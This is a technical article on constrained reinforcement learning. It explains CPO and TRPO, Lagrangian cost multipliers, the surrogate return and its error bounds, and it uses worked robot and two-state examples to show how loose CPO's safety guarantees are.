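# Constrained policy optimization with trust-region surrogate bounds

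## Reinforcement learning with cost limits, and the trust-region update

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained policy optimization is a form of reinforcement learning in which actions also incur costs, and the agent must keep its expected total cost under a limit that a designer sets in advance. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, the founding algorithm of this kind for neural networks. The paper gave the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble a new product, which could damage itself, the plant or people nearby if it were free to try anything while it learns. CPO adds a cost limit to an older algorithm, TRPO, which improves a policy in small steps of controlled size.

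### The decision process and its limit

A robot crossing a yard might earn reward in proportion to its speed and incur a cost of 1 for each time step it spends inside a marked hazard. At each step it observes a state s (its position and velocity), takes an action a (a set of motor torques) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and starting conditions together make up a Markov decision process. Adding one or more cost functions, each with its own limit, makes it a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 monograph.

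A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. For the robot it is a neural network with a long vector of parameters θ. The return of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average,

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ],

where the discount factor γ, a number just under 1, makes later rewards count for less. The cost return J_C(π) is the same sum with the cost C in place of the reward R. A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit, and the aim is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. Where there are several costs, each has its own limit and a feasible policy meets them all.

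Most of the theory uses two further quantities. The first is the discounted state distribution, d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s | π), which is the share of its discounted time that a policy spends in each state. (The literature also uses d for the cost limit, which is a number.) This distribution makes cost returns easier to interpret. With γ = 0.99, the discount weights sum to 100, so a robot that spends 3% of its discounted time in the hazard has a cost return of 3, and a limit of 5 allows up to 5%.

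The other is the advantage. The value V^π(s) is the return the policy expects from state s onward, and Q^π(s, a) is the return it expects if the first action is a. The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The cost advantage A_C^π is defined the same way for cost. At the edge of the hazard, running straight on probably has both a positive advantage, because the robot keeps its speed, and a positive cost advantage. The advantage always averages to zero over the policy's own choices in a state.

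The limit applies to the expected total, so a robot that collects a cost of 5 on every run has the same cost return as one that collects nothing on nineteen runs out of twenty and 100 on the other. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list alternatives, such as limiting the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold. Some applications need a limit that holds at every step. The expected discounted total is still the standard choice, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, use it for most of their survey because its theory is the best developed.

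That theory implies that the best policy may have to act at random. Suppose the robot chooses between two routes at the start. Going through the hazard gives a return of 100 and a cost return of 10, while going around it gives a return of 60 and a cost return of 0. If the limit is 5, always going through is infeasible, and always going around leaves the whole allowance unused. The best policy chooses each route with probability 1/2, which gives a return of 80 and a cost return of exactly 5 on average.

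When there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, a linear program finds this optimum, because return and cost return are both linear in how often a policy visits each state-action pair. A walking robot has continuous states and unknown transition probabilities, so the practical approach is to start from some θ and improve it step by step from experience.

### Why a limit and not a penalty weight

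Subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and training any ordinary algorithm on R − wC may not find the best policy within the cost limit. In the fork, going through then scores 100 − 10w and going round scores 60. If w is below 4, the robot always goes through and incurs twice the allowed cost. If w is above 4, it always goes round and gives up 20 points of return that it could have earned within the limit. If w is exactly 4, every mixture of the two routes has the same score, so maximizing the score does not single out the best mixture within the limit.

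Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, makes two objections to using a weighted penalty instead of a limit. First, a designer cannot work out the correct weight for a safety requirement before running the algorithm. Too small a weight yields unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight may yield an agent that learns nothing. Second, even a weight that produces a safe policy at the end of training does nothing to keep the agent safe during training, which matters if the robot is training in a real yard. He adds that there is usually a level below which reducing the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. A limit can be set at that level, whereas a weighted penalty keeps sacrificing reward for unnecessary reductions.

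In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) reach a similar view of deep learning in general. They show that in non-convex problems, there may be no penalty weight that gives the correct solution. Their example is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at most some ε less than 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but every weighted sum has its minimum at an end of the interval. Tuning weights also takes more computation. To train a network with half its parameters removed, a search over weights took seven full training runs, where a constrained method needs one. Their last argument, which may be the most persuasive for safety work, is about accountability. Raising a limit visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a weight has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning. They still consider a penalty suitable for a soft preference or for one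 objective among several.

A cost limit constrains only the behaviour that the cost function penalizes. If the designer forgets to mark a second hazard, the robot will incur no cost for running through it. Critics have objected that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Achiam accepts that costs need specifying, but replies that the techniques used to learn rewards from human data can also learn costs. He also conjectures that costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

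Lagrangian methods keep the weight but let the training process find it. They work with the function

L(π, ν) = J(π) − ν (J_C(π) − d),

in which the multiplier ν ≥ 0 acts as a price on cost. The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, measures the cost return, and then adjusts the price:

ν ← max(0, ν + α (J_C(π) − d)).

The penalty weight rises while the policy is over its cost limit and falls while the policy is under it, at a rate set by the step size α. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the case α = 0.

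The multiplier ν takes time to adjust, however. If the robot at the fork starts again with ν = 0 and α = 0.1, and relearns its best route after each change in ν, it goes through the hazard, exceeds the limit by 5, and ν rises by 0.5. After eight such iterations, all at twice the limit, ν reaches 4. One more increase makes the robot go around the hazard, ν then falls, and the robot can go on switching between routes indefinitely. A neural-network policy changes more gradually, but the lag and swings still occur. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognized problem even for methods with a single multiplier. Researchers are still working on steadier update rules. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), for instance, treats training as a feedback loop and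 designs a controller for the multiplier that includes the rule above as a special case.

A Lagrangian method produces a policy that meets the limit once training has converged. CPO's designers also wanted the limit to hold during training, so they needed to control each step.

### How far a policy may move in one step

The basic way to improve a policy is to follow the policy gradient, the vector of derivatives of J with respect to the parameters θ. The agent runs the current policy, estimates the gradient from the results, and moves θ a small distance along it. The difficulty is choosing how far to move. OpenAI's teaching page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* explains that two policies with similar parameters can perform very differently, so a single bad step can ruin a policy. Recovery may be slow because the agent collects its next batch of data with the damaged policy. For example,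 a robot that now falls over immediately will collect most of its data while lying on the ground.

The distance between parameters is a poor guide to how much a policy's behaviour changes. For example, a policy might go right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and left otherwise. Moving θ from 0 to 2 raises the probability of going right from 50% to 88%, but moving it the same distance from 6 to 8 raises that probability only from 99.75% to 99.97%.

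The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change in behaviour directly. For two distributions p and q over actions it is

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ),

which is zero when they agree and grows as they separate. It is not a true distance, since exchanging p and q changes its value. For the toy policy, with the new distribution first, it comes to about 0.33 for the first move and 0.0015 for the second. To compare whole policies one averages it over the states that the old policy visits; D̄_KL(π‖π_k) denotes this average, with π_k for the current policy.

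For a small parameter change x = θ − θ_k, the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x = 0, so the leading term is quadratic:

D̄_KL ≈ ½ xᵀHx.

The matrix H is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the policy's behaviour changes as the parameters move in each direction. The toy policy has one parameter, so H is a single number, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of going right. H is 0.25 at θ = 0 and about 0.0025 at θ = 6. With the divergence limited to 0.01, the quadratic approximation allows a step of about 0.28 at θ = 0, enough to shift p from 50% to 57%, and a step ten times as long at θ = 6.

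Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, built TRPO on this measure. Each update solves

maximize E[ A^{π_k}(s, a) ], with s from d^{π_k} and a from π,
subject to D̄_KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ.

The policies that satisfy the second line form the trust region, and δ is its radius; the robot-locomotion experiments in the 2015 paper used δ = 0.01. The first line is the surrogate return. It scores the new policy's actions by their advantage, but in the states that the old policy visited, because those are the states with data. If the new policy turns towards the hazard a step earlier, it will reach states that the old policy seldom visited, and the surrogate will still give them their old, small weight. The resulting error is negligible for very small steps, since the surrogate and the true return have the same gradient at π_k, up to a constant factor. The error grows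 with longer steps, so the trust region limits how far the new policy can move from the old one.

The theory behind TRPO supports a stricter update, which penalizes the largest divergence in any state with a coefficient so large that steps would be tiny. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed radius to allow longer steps. They also replaced the maximum with an average, which they called a heuristic, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. On a pole-balancing task, the only one small enough to try both, learning was somewhat faster with the average than with the maximum. The fixed radius mattered more. TRPO solved all the tasks, whereas the natural policy gradient, a closely related method that fixes a penalty coefficient and lets the step size vary, did well only on the two easier ones. It never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward,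 even with the best setting from a sweep.

Replacing the surrogate by its linear approximation g·x, where g is its gradient, and the divergence by ½xᵀHx gives a problem with an exact solution:

x = √( 2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g) ) H⁻¹g.

Multiplying by H⁻¹ shortens the step in directions where behaviour changes quickly, and the square root scales the result to reach the edge of the trust region. If H were the identity matrix, the step would point along the ordinary policy gradient.

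### Adding the cost limit

CPO keeps all of this and adds one line. Among the policies in the trust region, it chooses the one with the highest surrogate return whose predicted cost return is within the limit:

maximize E[ A^{π_k}(s, a) ]
subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C^{π_k}(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
and D̄_KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ,

with s drawn from d^{π_k} and a from π throughout. The prediction in the middle line starts from the current policy's cost return and adds the change that the cost advantages imply. Say the robot's cost return is 4.5, its limit 5 and γ = 0.99. The new policy may then have an average cost advantage of at most 0.005 per step, because the division by 1 − γ turns that into the remaining 0.5.

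In terms of the parameter change x, the same problem becomes

maximize g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where b is the gradient of the predicted cost return and c = J_C(π_k) − d is the amount by which the current policy exceeds its limit, here −0.5. Solving it also yields a price on cost, as in a Lagrangian method, but Achiam and colleagues compute that price from scratch at every update. It has no history to catch up with. A robot that suddenly discovers a fast route through the hazard should meet the right price at the very next step.

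"Constrained Policy Optimization" (2017) presented CPO as the first general-purpose method of its kind "with guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The guarantee is only "near" because the constraint limits the predicted cost, and the true cost can exceed that prediction by an amount that a performance bound caps in the worst case. The bound assumes exact advantages and an exact solution, but a working implementation estimates g, b, c and H from one batch of runs and then solves the linear and quadratic approximation. This approximation can be rough even for the toy policy, where at θ = 6 the longest permitted step back towards even odds has a true divergence of about 0.08, more than seven times the radius. CPO therefore checks each proposed step before accepting it, and has a separate recovery step for a policy that still ends up over its limit.

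This was enough to keep costs close to the limit on the simulated robots in the original paper. In his thesis four years later, Achiam reported that Safety Gym, a benchmark he had helped build in the meantime, had exposed CPO's limitations, and that he and his co-authors had returned to Lagrangian methods with a better-controlled multiplier.

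## Predicting the return and cost of a policy that has not been run

Each CPO update searches among many candidate policies but has data only from the current one. Running every candidate to measure its cost would be slow, and a robot in a real yard would incur that cost during the measurement. CPO instead uses the surrogate to predict the cost. The surrogate comes from an exact formula for the difference in cost between two policies, with one term replaced by a quantity the algorithm can estimate. The theory behind CPO bounds the error from this replacement.

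A process with two decisions is small enough to check by hand. In the starting state s0, the robot enters a narrow passage with probability p, and otherwise the episode ends. In the passage, state s1, it takes a shortcut that costs 1 with probability q, or else a free route, and then the episode ends. With γ = 0.9 and the cost falling one step after the start, the cost return is

J_C = 0.9 p q.

The current policy is π and a candidate is π′. Under π both probabilities are 0.1, which gives a cost return of 0.009. Under π′ both are 0.2, which gives 0.036. The true increase is 0.027, and a good prediction should come close to that without requiring π′ to be run.

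### The performance-difference identity

The exact formula comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A^π(s, a) ], with s from d^{π′} and a from π′.

The advantages here are computed for the old policy, but the states and actions come from the new one. The new policy's return differs from the old policy's by exactly the discounted total of these advantages. It is therefore higher if, in the states it reaches, the new policy tends to choose actions that are better than average under the old policy's values.

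The proof is short. The advantage A^π(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of R_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t), where R_t is the reward at step t. Let the new policy run, and add up this quantity along the way with the usual discounting:

Σ γᵗ [ R_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t) ] = Σ γᵗ R_t − V^π(s_0).

The values cancel in pairs. V^π(s_1), for example, appears with weight +γ at step 0 and −γ at step 1, so only the value of the starting state remains. Averaging over runs of the new policy turns the left side into its expected discounted sum of advantages and the right side into J(π′) − J(π), because both policies start from the same distribution of states and the average of V^π over that distribution is J(π). Grouping the sum by state instead of by time step gives the identity.

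Nothing in the argument depends on R being a reward, so the identity also holds for costs. In the example, the old policy's cost value is 0.1 in the passage and 0.009 at the start. Entering the passage therefore has a cost advantage of 0.09 − 0.009 = 0.081, and stopping has −0.009. In the passage, the shortcut has a cost advantage of 0.9 and the free route −0.1. Averaged over the new policy's choices, these come to

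s0: 0.2 × 0.081 − 0.8 × 0.009 = 0.009,
s1: 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1.

The new policy always visits s0, and it visits s1 with discounted weight 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The total is 0.009 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.027, as it should be.

### Replacing the new policy's states with the old ones

Most of the terms in the identity can be obtained before the new policy runs. The algorithm can estimate A^π from the old policy's data and compute π′(a|s) by feeding any recorded state into the candidate network. It lacks d^{π′}, the distribution of states that the new policy would visit, because this depends on how every change in behaviour affects the states that follow.

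The surrogate puts d^π in its place:

J(π′) − J(π) ≈ 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A^π(s, a) ], with s from d^π and a from π′.

In the example, the only difference is that the passage keeps its old weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The predicted increase in cost is then 0.009 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.018, which is 0.009 too low.

Writing Δp and Δq for the changes in the two probabilities shows where it went:

0.9 (p + Δp)(q + Δq) − 0.9 pq = 0.9 q Δp + 0.9 p Δq + 0.9 Δp Δq.

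Each of the three terms on the right equals 0.009. The surrogate includes the effect of entering the passage more often with behavior there unchanged, and the effect of taking the shortcut more often with the number of visits unchanged. It omits the product of the two changes, which is the cost of the extra shortcuts on the extra visits.

Schulman and colleagues give a general version of this explanation in an appendix. They run both policies with the same random seed, so that the two choose the same action as often as possible. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement but not for later ones, so its error comes only from runs with at least two disagreements. Here, in 10% of runs, the new policy enters where the old one would have stopped, and in 10% of those runs it then takes a shortcut that the old policy would have declined. With the discount, this gives 0.9 × 0.1 ×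 0.1 = 0.009.

This is also why the surrogate is exact to first order. Let Ā(s) be the average of A^π(s, a) over the new policy's actions in state s. Subtracting the surrogate from the identity leaves

error = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s [ d^{π′}(s) − d^π(s) ] Ā(s).

Both factors are zero when π′ = π. The second is zero because a policy's advantages average to zero over its own choices. For a small parameter change, each factor is roughly proportional to the size of the change, so their product is roughly proportional to its square. If p and q rise to only 0.15, the predicted increase halves to 0.009, but the error falls to 0.00225, a quarter of its previous value.

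The error can have either sign. If p rises to 0.2 while q falls to 0.05, the true cost does not change, but the surrogate predicts an increase of 0.0045. For a cost limit, the dangerous case is when both changes push the cost up. With a limit of 0.03, the original candidate's predicted cost return of 0.009 + 0.018 = 0.027 looks acceptable, but its true cost return of 0.036 is over the limit.

The prediction gets much worse when the old policy rarely visits the state that matters. Suppose p rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and q rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The surrogate predicts an increase of about 0.015, but the true increase is about 0.080. The surrogate gives almost no weight to the robot's new recklessness in the passage because the old policy was almost never there. Kakade and Langford described the same problem for rewards and called it a measure mismatch. A policy may have little to gain in the states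 it visits now, even when it could gain a great deal in the states an optimal policy would visit. They proposed starting the agent from a wider spread of states, which is possible only if the environment permits it.

### Bounding the error

Achiam and colleagues bound the error for any pair of policies. Their derivation starts from a more general identity, in which an arbitrary function f of the state takes the place of the value function. Define

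δ_f(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ f(s′) − f(s).

The same cancellation as before shows that, for any policy π,

J(π) = E[ f(s_0) ] + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ δ_f ], with s from d^π and a from π.

Write this down for π′ and for π and subtract. The terms in f(s_0) cancel, since both policies have the same starts. Let m(s) be the average of δ_f in state s when the new policy chooses the action. Then

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · { L_f + Σ_s [ d^{π′}(s) − d^π(s) ] m(s) },

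where L_f is the change in the average of δ_f when the actions come from π′ instead of π but the states still come from d^π. The algorithm can estimate L_f from old data. The sum that follows it is the error.

The size of the error depends on f. Choosing f = V^π turns m into Ā and L_f into the surrogate. With f = 0 there is no look-ahead, so the prediction in the example leaves out the consequences of entering the passage and is only 0.009. With f = V^{π′}, the new policy's own value function, m is zero in every state and the prediction is exactly 0.027. This last choice is unusable in practice because it would require evaluating every candidate policy first. Achiam and colleagues use this case to point out that the size of the penalty reflects how far f is from V^{π′}.

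The next step separates the two factors in the error. By Hölder's inequality,

| Σ_s [ d^{π′}(s) − d^π(s) ] m(s) | ≤ ‖d^{π′} − d^π‖₁ · ε_f,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences over all states and ε_f is the largest value of |m(s)| in any state. This treats all of the shift in visits as if it fell on the worst state. Hölder's inequality offers other pairs of norms too, and Achiam and colleagues thought that some of them might lead to useful new bounds.

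What remains is to bound the shift in visits by something that the algorithm can measure, namely the change in the policy. The measure is the total variation between the two policies' action choices in a state,

D_TV(s) = ½ Σ_a | π′(a|s) − π(a|s) |,

which for two actions is simply the change in the probability of either one. The lemma states that

‖d^{π′} − d^π‖₁ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[ D_TV(s) ], with s from d^π.

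Achiam and colleagues prove it by inverting matrices, but there is an easier route, which *FERPO* (2026) also follows. Let P and P′ be the state-to-state transition matrices under the old and new policies, and μ the distribution of starting states. A state distribution consists of the starting states plus whatever flows in from the previous step, so

d^π = (1 − γ)μ + γP d^π,

and likewise for π′. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

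d^{π′} − d^π = γP′(d^{π′} − d^π) + γ(P′ − P) d^π.

Moving two distributions forward with the same transition matrix cannot push them further apart. The norm of the first term on the right is therefore at most γ‖d^{π′} − d^π‖₁. Taking that to the left side and dividing by 1 − γ leaves

‖d^{π′} − d^π‖₁ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · ‖(P′ − P) d^π‖₁.

In a given state, an action leads to the same distribution over next states whichever policy chose it, so the two policies' next-state distributions differ by at most Σ_a |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| = 2D_TV(s). Averaging this bound over d^π completes the proof of the lemma.

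Putting the pieces together gives the main theorem of the CPO paper. The true difference J(π′) − J(π) lies within

2γ ε_f/(1 − γ)² · E[ D_TV(s) ]

of the prediction L_f/(1 − γ), on either side. Reward needs the lower side. With f = V^π and ε the largest |Ā(s)| in any state,

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A^π(s, a) ] − 2γε/(1 − γ)² · E[ D_TV(s) ].

Cost needs the upper side, with ε_C defined in the same way from the cost advantages:

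J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_C^π(s, a) ] + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · E[ D_TV(s) ].

In both lines, s is sampled from d^π and a from π′. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from summing the advantages over time. The other comes from the lemma, which accounts for how a change in the robot's course continues to affect the states it visits. Together they make the penalty large when the discount factor is close to 1. The coefficient 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 180 for γ = 0.9 and 79,600 for γ = 0.995, the value used in the CPO experiments.

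In the example, ε_C is 0.1, which comes from the passage. The old policy spends 0.1 of its discounted time at s0, 0.009 in the passage and the rest in the end state, where there are no choices to make. The average total variation is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0109, so the penalty is 180 × 0.1 × 0.0109 ≈ 0.196. The upper bound on the increase in cost is therefore 0.018 + 0.196 ≈ 0.214, while the true increase is 0.027.

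The penalty is almost 22 times the actual error of 0.009. Hölder's inequality accounts for a factor of 2. Half of the shift in visits is weight leaving the end state, which has no cost advantage, but the inequality applies the passage's cost advantage to that half as well. Another factor of 10 comes from the lemma's allowance for lasting effects, but in this process a robot that enters the passage is back on the common course one step later, because every episode ends there. The remaining 9% comes from treating the change in q as if it could alter where the robot goes next. In a process where one wrong turn led to a permanently different region, much more of the allowance for lasting effects would be needed.

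### From total variation to KL divergence

TRPO and CPO limit the average KL divergence, so the bound needs one more conversion. Pinsker's inequality relates the two measures in a single state,

D_TV ≤ √(D_KL / 2),

and Jensen's inequality, in the form that the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, carries this over to all states:

E[ D_TV(s) ] ≤ √( ½ E[ D_KL(π′‖π)[s] ] ).

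The right side can replace the average total variation in every bound above. The bounds then depend on the quantity that the trust region controls, so they limit how far a single update can overshoot.

The conversion loosens the bound. In the example, the KL divergence is about 0.044 in each of the two states and averages about 0.0048. The square root of half that average is 0.049, compared with an average total variation of 0.0109. Pinsker's inequality contributes a factor of about 1.5 to this gap. Jensen's contributes a factor of 3, because most of the discounted time falls in the end state, where nothing changed. The allowed increase in cost grows from 0.214 to about 0.90, which is no constraint, since even a robot that always enters the passage and always takes the shortcut has a cost return of only 0.9.

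### An average in place of a maximum

The idea of subtracting a penalty from the surrogate is older than CPO. Kakade and Langford worked with mixtures, where the new policy follows a target policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Their penalty is

2γα²ε / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α)) ),

with ε now measuring the target policy's average advantage in its worst state. The formula told them how large α could safely be, and they built an algorithm, conservative policy iteration, that moves towards a greedy policy by that much at a time. Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, because every update adds another policy to the mix.

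*Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) chooses each new policy by maximizing a lower bound on its improvement, and stops when no policy has a positive bound. Both this bound and TRPO's depend on the largest change in the policy in any state. TRPO's bound applies to any pair of stochastic policies, but its penalty is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage of any action, times the square of the largest total variation between the two policies in any state.

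Achiam and colleagues' bound implies TRPO's. The average total variation is at most the maximum, and ε is at most twice the maximum total variation times the largest advantage. Substituting both gives TRPO's penalty, including its factor of 4. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021), a journal successor to the 2013 paper, uses the average total variation in that paper's bound and obtains a still smaller penalty. The shifts in visits sum to zero over all states, so adding a constant to every Ā(s) leaves the error unchanged. Choosing the best constant lets the paper replace ε with half the gap between the largest and smallest Ā(s).

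Turned round so that they limit cost, the five bounds give these penalties for the two-state example, where the actual error is 0.009:

| Bound | Measure of policy change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | mixture weight, here 1/9 | 1.00 |
| Pirotta and colleagues | maximum over states | 0.90 |
| Schulman and colleagues | maximum over states, squared | 3.24 |
| Achiam and colleagues | average over visited states | 0.196 |
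| Metelli and colleagues | average over visited states | 0.098 |

The mixture in the first row combines the old policy with one that always enters and always takes the shortcut. Kakade and Langford's bound is sometimes tighter than CPO's. If the target policy differs completely from the old one in every state, averaging over states does not reduce CPO's penalty, and the extra α in Kakade and Langford's denominator makes their penalty smaller. They also report that their bound holds with equality for every α in a certain two-state process. Achiam and colleagues call their own bounds tight only in the sense that the prediction, penalty and true difference are all zero when the policies are identical.

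Besides being smaller than the maximum, the average can be estimated from the states in an algorithm's batch, whereas the maximum ranges over states that the robot may never have reached. The CPO bound also justified TRPO's limit on the average KL divergence, which had been a heuristic. With exact values and a finite number of states, a better bound also permits larger steps. Conservative policy iteration always uses an α below 1 and only approaches the optimum. The version by Metelli and colleagues can move all the way to its target, and they prove that it reaches the optimal policy in a finite number of iterations if that policy is unique and every policy visits every state.

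The average hides large changes in rare states. In the case where p started at 0.01 and q jumped to 0.9, the passage contributes only 0.0007 to the average total variation, although the robot's behaviour there changed almost completely. The bound compensates for this through ε_C, which rises to 0.8. ε_C is still a maximum over all states, and it is the one quantity in the penalty that the algorithm cannot obtain from its data. *Align and Filter* (2026), which builds a current method on the same kind of lower bound, notes that the difficulty of evaluating ε is an obstacle to optimizing the bound exactly. CPO does not calculate the penalty either, and relies on the trust region instead.

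Neither bound can be used as written without discounting, because 1/(1 − γ) becomes infinite. For tasks that run indefinitely, with cost averaged per step, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a counterpart that compares the two policies' long-run state distributions. A constant σ* takes the place of the discount factor. σ* is tighter and easier to compute than the constant in an earlier version, which was based on the average number of steps needed to reach a given state.

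Language-model training is usually undiscounted too, but each response ends after some number of tokens T. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove two bounds for this case. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first bound's penalty is 2T(T − 1) times the square of the maximum total variation, and the second's is 4 times the total variation summed over a typical response. If every token's distribution shifts by 0.001, the penalties for a response of 100 tokens are 0.02 and 0.4, so the first bound is tighter. At 10,000 tokens they are 200 and 40. The second bound is then tighter, but neither is informative, because the expected reward cannot change by more than 1. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) finds the same pattern for image-generating models, with the quadratic bound tighter for small policy changes and the linear one tighter for larger changes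 or longer horizons. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, went back to using the maximum total variation. They derive several bounds, take the smallest penalty among them, and update the policy without the responses in which it has moved too far.

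## How much violation the theory permits in one step

The penalty in the cost bound depends on the divergence between two policies, and the trust region keeps that divergence at or below δ. Suppose CPO solves its update exactly, with exact advantages. The constraint keeps the predicted cost return of the new policy π_{k+1} within the limit d, and the true cost return can exceed the prediction only by the penalty. Substituting δ into the penalty gives the guarantee that Achiam and colleagues prove for cost:

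J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

For the return, they prove that

J(π_{k+1}) − J(π_k) ≥ − √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

The second result holds because the current policy is a candidate with a surrogate gain of zero. The best candidate therefore has a surrogate gain of at least zero, and its true gain is lower than its surrogate gain by at most the penalty. This argument works only if the current policy is feasible. Otherwise the cost constraint may rule it out, and every remaining candidate may have a negative surrogate gain.

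The cost guarantee needs only that some policy in the trust region meets the constraint. It bounds the new policy's cost relative to the limit d, not the previous policy's cost, so overshoots do not add up across updates, although falls in return can.

### Why nobody knows ε in advance

The quantity ε_C is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. It depends on π_{k+1}, so it isn't known until the algorithm has solved the update. Even then, the maximum covers states that the robot has never reached.

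The trust region does not limit ε_C much either, because it limits only the average divergence. Li and colleagues prove that, for language models, limiting the expected divergence over a whole response does not limit the divergence at a single token.

Only the range of possible costs is certain beforehand. If the cost at each step is 0 or 1 and γ = 0.995, a cost return lies between 0 and 200, so ε_C is at most 200.

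### The guarantee at CPO's own settings

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. With these values, √(2δ)γ is 0.141 and 1/(1 − γ)² is 40,000, so the guarantee allows an excess of about 5,630 × ε_C. Two of their tasks had a limit of 10. Since the cost return is at most 200, it can exceed that limit by at most 190, and the guarantee is vacuous once ε_C passes 0.034. ε_C reaches that value if, in even one state, the new policy's next action adds the equivalent of a 3.4% chance of one more time step in the hazard.

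The bound is weaker still in the Point-Gather task, where a simulated point robot collects apples among eight bombs and each bomb it hits adds 1 to the cost. The cost limit was 0.1, but once ε_C exceeds 0.0014, the bound permits even a policy that hits all eight bombs.

Conversely, if ε_C is 0.1 and the excess must be at most 1, δ has to be about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Step length is proportional to √δ, so each step would be about 560 times shorter than CPO's. The table repeats both calculations for other discount factors, with the limit always at 5% of the largest possible cost return.

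| γ | Largest cost return | Excess allowed per unit of ε_C, at δ = 0.01 | ε_C at which the guarantee is vacuous | δ that caps the excess at a tenth of the limit, if ε_C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7 | 0.75 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 | 0.068 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,630 | 0.034 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000 | 0.0067 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The last column is too pessimistic, because ε_C does not stay at 0.1 as the steps get shorter. It is at most twice the largest total variation times the largest advantage, which Li and colleagues build into their bounds. If ε_C is 0.1 at δ = 0.01 and shrinks in proportion to the step, the permitted excess shrinks in proportion to δ. The excess then falls to 1 at a δ of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is still far below the radius people use, but the steps are 24 times shorter than CPO's instead of 560 times.

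### An update that keeps every policy feasible

The theory also supports an update with no violation at all. It puts the penalties into the problem itself:

maximize E[ A^{π_k}(s, a) ] − α √D̄_KL(π‖π_k)
subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C^{π_k}(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) + β √D̄_KL(π‖π_k) ≤ d,

with s from d^{π_k} and a from π. The bounds dictate the coefficients, α = √2 γε/(1 − γ) and β = √2 γε_C/(1 − γ)². The left side of the constraint is now an upper bound on the true cost return, so any policy that satisfies it is feasible. The current policy always satisfies it, since its divergence from itself is zero. If training starts from a feasible policy, every later policy is feasible too and the return never falls.

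Achiam and colleagues rejected this update because the penalties are large when the discount factor is close to 1. With γ = 0.995 and ε_C = 0.1, β is about 5,630. If the robot's cost return is 9.5 and its limit is 10, a step that leaves the predicted cost unchanged may then have a divergence of at most 8 × 10⁻⁹, less than a millionth of CPO's δ.

Fixing the coefficients in advance at safely high values creates a further difficulty. For short steps, both √D̄_KL and the gain in surrogate return grow in proportion to the length of the step. If α is large enough, the penalty α√D̄_KL outweighs the gain at every length, and the best solution is to leave the policy unchanged.

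CPO therefore drops both penalties and limits the divergence to δ instead. In the robot example, this allows a policy step over a thousand times longer. But the constraint now applies to a prediction rather than an upper bound, so the new policy can exceed its limit. If it does, the next trust region may contain no policy that meets the constraint.

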